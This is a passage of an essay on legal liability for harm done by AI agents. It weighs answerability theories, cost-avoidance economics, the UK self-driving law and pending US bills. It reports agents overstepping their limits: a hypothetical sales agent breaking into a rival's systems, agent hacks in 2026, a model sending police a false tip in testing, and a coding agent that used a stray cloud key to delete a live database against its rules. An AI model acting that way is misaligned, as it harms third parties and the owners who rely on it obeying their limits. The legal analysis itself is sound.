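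A promise to take responsibility for someone else's actions works for money, since a guarantor can fairly be made to pay another person's debt, but it works badly for blame. Someone who offers in advance to take the blame for a colleague's mistakes has still not made them, and no court would let a volunteer serve someone else's sentence. Ticking a box is also poor evidence of a considered choice, since few people read what they are accepting.

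The philosopher Maximilian Kiener rejected the commander's promise in 2022 and defended a more modest one, in which people make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, before or after it happens, without thereby becoming liable to blame or punishment. In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he argued that a person can owe others an answer for harm without being at fault. Most people already believe something like this about accidents. A careful lorry driver who hits a child is not to blame, but we would think badly of one who drove on because they felt they had nothing to apologise for.

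Kiener's position resembles the Food Safety Act rule that Duff calls strict answerability. But Kiener is concerned with what people morally owe each other, whereas Duff's shopkeeper risks a conviction if the answer is inadequate. In another article, *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener reverses Matthias's conclusion, arguing that AI leaves an abundance of responsible people and that the practical difficulty is how to deal with them all.

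This describes the shop case better than a gap does. The owner can explain why the agent had a browser and no limits. The firm that sold the sales assistant can explain why the assistant did not ask before logging in somewhere new, and the company that trained the model can explain what its tests showed. Asking all of them is fair because explaining takes little effort. But the rival wants its losses repaid, and their explanations will not settle who pays. Recovery may even become harder if each party blames the others. Coco describes a related "problem of many hands," in which so many people contribute to an AI system that it becomes hard to single out one as responsible.

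### Punishing the machine

Criminal lawyers describe a similar gap. Coco separates crimes that people commit with AI from "hard AI crimes", which nobody can trace to a person's wrongful act. The term belongs to a debate that Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch started in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor developed it in a 2024 article, using the example of a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent this. The designer did nothing wrong and the agent cannot deserve punishment, so a court cannot legitimately punish anyone.

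Nerantzi and Sartor suggest focusing on deterrence instead of blame in such cases, under rules separate from criminal law. Economists have long modelled the criminal as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. A machine might fit that model better than most people do. If it treats a sanction as a loss, the threat of the sanction can change what it does, even though blaming it would be pointless.

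Fines could work for a trading program whose objective is a sum of money, because a designer can subtract a fine from that sum. They are less promising for an agent that a shopkeeper has told in ordinary words to double sales. Such an agent may have no stable quantity to subtract a fine from, and a warning about fines is just more text among the web pages and emails it reads. Someone also has to build the sensitivity to fines into the agent, so in practice the proposal needs a duty on developers, which a court can enforce in the usual way.

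Abbott and Sarch argued against punishing AI, though they are sometimes cited as advocates of it. In first making the best case for it they could, they noted that courts already convict companies, which have no feelings, by attributing employees' states of mind to them, and that strict-liability offences require no guilty mind for part of the crime. They added that convicting an AI system could publicly condemn the harm and give the people behind the system a reason to prevent it. But they concluded that punishing AI would have significant drawbacks and require radical legal changes. They preferred modest changes to the criminal law on people, along with wider civil liability. One change they discussed was a statute under which an AI system would have a designated responsible person, who could be guilty of failing to supervise it.

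Coco objects that criminal law addresses beings who can experience punishment, and that an AI system can neither suffer consequences nor feel guilt. It is also unclear how to punish an AI system, and the comparison with companies does not help much. When a company is fined, its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. A fine on an AI system would come out of its owner's money, so it would be simpler to fine the owner. Deleting the agent would achieve little if someone could start another copy.

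In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026), Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons. They reject both legal personality for AI systems and the view that such systems are "mere tools". Under their position, a court could examine in detail how an agent behaved, but only people or companies could be defendants.

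### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists instead look for the rule that minimizes the combined cost of harm and prevention. In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever could avoid them most cheaply.

Suppose each launch causes an average of £100 of harm if nobody takes any care. For £20 a launch, the launcher can halve the harm by setting limits and checking the agent's work. For £2 a launch, the developer can cut the harm by 75%, for example by making the agent ask before it uses a new login. If both take care, the launcher's efforts halve the harm left after the developer's.

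| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| Launcher only | £20 | £50 | £70 |
| Developer only | £2 | £25 | £27 |
| Both | £22 | £12.50 | £34.50 |

If the developer takes no care, the launcher's care is worthwhile because it costs £20 and prevents £50 of harm. Once the developer has taken care, the launcher's £20 prevents only £12.50 of harm, so spending it makes society £7.50 worse off. The developer's care is cheap because one piece of engineering serves every customer, while each launcher has to start again with every task.

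American judges sometimes use a similar calculation to decide whether someone was negligent, comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. On these figures, a launcher who skips the £20 precaution is careless if the agent is badly built but reasonable if it is well built. Launchers can act on that only if they know how well built their agent is. Published comparisons between models, like Anthropic's sandbox tests, therefore matter to the launcher's legal position as well as the developer's.

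Harm also varies widely between tasks around the £100 average. If the developer takes no care, the launcher's £20 precaution is worth taking whenever a launch threatens more than £40 of harm. If the developer does take care, that threshold rises to £160. An agent that only drafts leaflets falls below the higher threshold. An agent with logins to the shop's bank and suppliers might threaten £1,000 of harm, and the launcher's precaution would still prevent £125 of it after the developer's care. The launcher can tell these launches apart in advance, but the developer usually cannot.

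On these figures, a rule that puts the whole loss on one party can remove the other's financial reason to take care. If only launchers pay for the loss, and they cannot tell safe agents from unsafe ones, the developer gains nothing by spending £2. Launchers then spend £20 each, and the total is £70 when it could have been £27. If launchers can tell the difference, they should be willing to pay up to £45 more for the safer agent, which gives a developer ample reason to build it. If only developers pay for the loss, they will take care, but an owner connecting an agent to a bank account will have no financial reason to spend £20 protecting strangers.

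### How often people launch, and who can pay

People can take reasonable care each time they do something risky and still do it too often. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that negligence law does little about this, because people who take reasonable care pay nothing for the harm they still cause, however often they take the risk. They have a reason to cut back only if they must pay for that harm.

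Even when the developer takes care, each launch costs society £27 in harm and precautions. Suppose that a launch is worth only £10 to the owner, who pays a flat monthly subscription. Over 400 launches, the owner gains £4,000 and society bears £10,800. If the developer has to pay for the harm and passes the cost on at £27 a launch, the owner will stop. Under a flat subscription, an extra launch costs the owner nothing, so developer liability won't give the owner a reason to stop. Charging by use is better, but AI companies that do so generally charge for computing, and a dangerous launch may use no more computing than a harmless one.

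Making launchers pay fails for a different reason if they have little money. Suppose the £100 of expected harm comes from a one-in-20,000 chance of a £2 million disaster, and the shop is worth £50,000. A court can take no more than that, so the owner's expected payment is only £2.50 a launch. Halving the risk would save the owner £1.25, so an owner concerned only with money would not spend £20 to do it. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer charged more for risky access.

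The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relies on the same point for extreme cases. In July 2026 it published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. One of the bill's findings is that no individual victim or deployer could absorb or insure a loss on that scale. The same may be true of some developers, since a volunteer group that releases an open model may have less money than the florist who uses it.

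In a comment in an Arizona law journal, Pearson (2026) goes further in protecting launchers, proposing a "negligence shield" for end users because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. That reasoning is persuasive for the inner workings of a model, which a florist cannot judge, but much less so for the choice of which logins to give the agent. If the shield also covered an owner who had handed over bank passwords for a leaflet campaign, it would remove the easiest protection available in the cases where the launcher knows more than the developer.

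### Immunity in a self-driving car

Britain has already chosen between launcher and developer for self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge" is someone in a self-driving car who is in a position to take over but is not driving. While an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car goes through a red light, the company responsible for its authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. The company can also commit an offence by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

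The immunity has limits. If the car signals that the user must take over, the user has a driver's responsibilities again once the time allowed runs out. The user must also make sure that the car is insured and fit for the road. If nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. A separate Act of 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government planned to have the whole 2024 scheme working in the second half of 2027.

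Parliament gave users immunity only in cars that a regulator has authorised as able to drive safely and legally without a human watching. Driving is one activity, with a detailed code of rules. No regulator has tested an AI agent on everything a shopkeeper might ask of it, so a general immunity for launchers would relieve them without making anyone else responsible. It would, however, free the owner in variant B, who resembles a passenger more than a driver, from the fear of criminal proceedings over a break-in that nobody wanted. Immunity would be more suitable for an agent with one narrow job, such as reordering stock from approved suppliers.

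The rule about taking over is easier to apply to agents. An agent could stop when it encountered something outside its limits and pass the decision to the owner, who would be responsible for what happened next. Legislators would have to require that the owner get a fair amount of time to respond. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility by having the agent send an alert at three in the morning and carry on a minute later.

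### The AI LEAD Act

American legislators have focused on civil claims. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* sets separate rules for developers and deployers. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own purposes or for a third party, so the term includes the launcher.

A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care over the system's design, instructions or warnings, and for breaking an express promise about the product. The developer would also be strictly liable for harm from a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, even after taking "all possible care". This covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as proper use. A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative.

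Under the main rule, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Owning or using a licensed system would not be enough.

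The owner in variant A, who wanted the break-in, intentionally misused the agent and would be liable under the bill. The owner in variant B would not be liable. More surprisingly, the owner in variant C would not be liable either, because a shopkeeper who uses a sales agent to increase sales is using it as intended, even after reading many warnings. The bill would displace state law only where the two conflict, so the rival might still have an ordinary negligence claim against the owner in variant C. Even switching off a safeguard might not count as a substantial modification if the developer supplied the switch, since the developer would have authorised the change.

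Under the bill, if the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss a deployer who has neither modified nor misused the system. But if the developer is insolvent, beyond the court's jurisdiction or otherwise cannot be held to account, the deployer may be liable to the same extent as the developer would have been. A florist running a free model from a foreign company could then be strictly liable for a design defect that no florist could have detected. The florist could seek reimbursement from the developer, but that right is worth little against a company that is bankrupt or out of reach. The rule is a sensible way to get victims paid, and it would encourage businesses to choose developers who can pay. It would be fairer if it applied only to businesses large enough to make that choice sensibly.

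The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it would cover the rival's kind of loss, which English negligence law rarely does. But the section on who may sue lists the federal and state attorneys general, "an individual" and classes of individuals, while elsewhere the bill uses "person" to include companies. If the rival is a limited company, a court might hold that it has to rely on an attorney general to sue, even though the bill's headings refer to liability for harm to a "business or consumer".

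Senator Durbin introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Committee on the Judiciary (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It has not become law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill's purpose as a safety net of minimal protection while states are passing many different measures.

### Two bills written after the agent hacks

After the Hugging Face breach, Senator Hawley, who also sponsored the AI LEAD Act, and Senator Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, already describes it as introduced. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create criminal and civil liability.

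*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the fault standards in a US senator's AI agent liability bill. Operators, who correspond to launchers, would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

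The operators' standard, as worded there, combines knowledge with recklessness, and the outcome in variant C would depend on how it combines them. Roll Call describes the standard more simply as liability for "reckless deployment". Under that version, the owner in variant C could be guilty if going ahead after the warnings was unreasonable. If prosecutors had to prove that the owner knew the agent would do damage, the same owner would probably be acquitted. The owner in variant B would not be guilty under either reading, because that owner never thought of the danger.

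Developers would face a stricter test than launchers, because "should have known" is a negligence standard. The test also requires knowledge only of what the agent can do in general. After the incidents of 2026, hardly any leading developer could deny knowing that its agents can hack, so trials would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That is a sensible question for a civil court, but Murphy has also raised the possibility of prison for executives whose products do damage. Prison would be hard to justify for an executive who had merely misjudged how strong a safeguard needed to be.

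Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who doubted that the present statute covers these hacks, was also unsure that amending it would help. He told Johnson that laws of this kind are supposed to be technology-neutral. Under a special rule for agents, a company might commit a crime if its agent got into someone's network by accident, but not if its ordinary software did. That difference is defensible if agents get into other systems more often, but courts would have to decide what counts as an agent.

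Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has gone furthest towards making developers pay. On 7 October 2026 she released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. It is a discussion draft, published for comment before any formal introduction. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that the draft would make it easier for third parties, such as the rival, to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

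| Measure | Launcher | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Generally immune while an authorised car drives itself | Regulatory penalties, and offences over safety information | Enacted; full operation planned for late 2027 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liable for substantial modification or intentional misuse, or in place of an absent developer | Liable for carelessness and broken promises; strictly liable for dangerous defects | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
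| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for reckless deployment | Criminal and civil liability for inadequate safeguards, if it should have known the agent could hack | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Not the target | Civil liability despite reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

On the earlier figures, the CLAIM draft would give developers a reason to spend £2 on each launch and to charge for the remaining £25 of harm. It would give launchers no new reason to limit an agent's access. A developer sued over the break-in could reasonably want the owner to contribute if the agent had received logins it did not need. The AI LEAD Act would not support that contribution in variants B and C. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closer to placing each duty on the person able to perform it, though its criminal penalties make drafting mistakes more serious.

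### Contracts that move the loss

Whatever rule a legislature chooses, the developer and the launcher may change its effect by contract. A developer that is liable to the rival could require the customer, in its terms, to reimburse it. The florist would click "agree" and end up paying, even though the statute was meant to make developers pay.

Such a term may be useful between two large companies. A bank that launches thousands of agents might prefer a lower price and arrange its own insurance. A small shop lacks bargaining power and the information to judge the risk. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting liability in contracts with deployers, and would make such terms unenforceable. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cancel any contract between businesses that shifts a leading developer's liability onto others. It would treat the developer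 as the model's manufacturer unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable to the victim for the full amount, which they would then divide according to how much each had contributed to the harm. Like California's AB 316, the bill would bar the defence that the AI acted on its own.

Making each defendant liable for the victim's full loss benefits the rival, who can sue whichever defendant has money and leave the defendants to settle their shares among themselves. It may be hard on a florist who was 5% responsible but is the only defendant still in business.

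### The White House's case for existing law

The Trump administration argues that these bills are largely unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former adviser on AI, say existing liability law works better than new rules, Stanciuc reports. Bessent told Congress in September that AI will be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". A respectable argument for this view is that a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, while a court can examine what went wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is similarly confident in existing principles. Paul Ohm, who wants strict liability for developers, also told senators that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new situations, according to Roll Call.

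Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that existing law is adequate. Stanciuc reports his warning that an agent might act in ways that would make a person a criminal, yet leave nobody liable under the law as it stands. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) supports using liability to control agents but calls for legal changes that would make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

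Weil's warning is correct if the owner and the developer were both careful, because neither is then liable in negligence and neither has the intention that American hacking law requires. It is too strong if either was careless, because a claim may then exist, although purely financial loss is difficult to recover in England and many American states. Bessent's statement seems to describe strict developer liability, which is closer to Trahan's draft than to the law Bessent was defending. An administration that meant it literally would have to support new legislation.

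The administration has also pressured AI companies by means that lack the force of law. In late September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. The president called the commitments "morally binding", Roll Call reports. The rival could not sue anybody for breaking a moral commitment. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stanciuc.

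In Congress, the administration's approach competes with a broader proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. The override could put California's bar on blaming the AI at risk.

### Instructions, access and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, could act without waiting for Congress. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opposed "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" when discussing agents (Brinsa, 2026, *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*). He argued that when a tool does what a person tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system was out of control, the records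 later showed that it had followed its instructions. He also suggested that the FTC's authority over companies that hide data breaches might extend to AI developers.

Ferguson's rule works well for variant A but gives no clear answer for variant B, because whether the agent was doing what it had been told depends on how much a vague instruction includes. His earlier opinions suggest that he would not simply blame the developer. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews. He thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to break the law. In Brinsa's reading, Ferguson cares about direction, knowledge, control and conduct.

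An incident in April 2026 shows why instructions alone are not enough. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent from the company Cursor, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent ran into a login problem, it found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. The backups were lost too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it. The agent broke written safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

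PocketOS was both the launcher and the victim, so nobody could accuse it of risking other people's data for profit. Several parties could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the key out of the agent's reach and stored the backups elsewhere. The cloud provider could have required confirmation before deleting live data. Cursor could have made its agent stop and ask, and Anthropic could have trained the model to follow the rules more reliably. The easiest precautions were probably the confirmation step and the separate backups, and neither was up to Anthropic.

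Brinsa concludes that the word "developer" is too imprecise to settle liability, because a model maker, an application company and a business customer can each control a different part of what happens. A court dividing PocketOS's loss would have to compare each party's precautions. It would probably leave PocketOS with a substantial share, because a business that gives an agent access to live data should expect mistakes and keep a backup. If the deleted database had belonged to a stranger, PocketOS would owe the stranger its share of the loss, and the only precaution at issue on the victim's side would be whether the stranger had kept backups.
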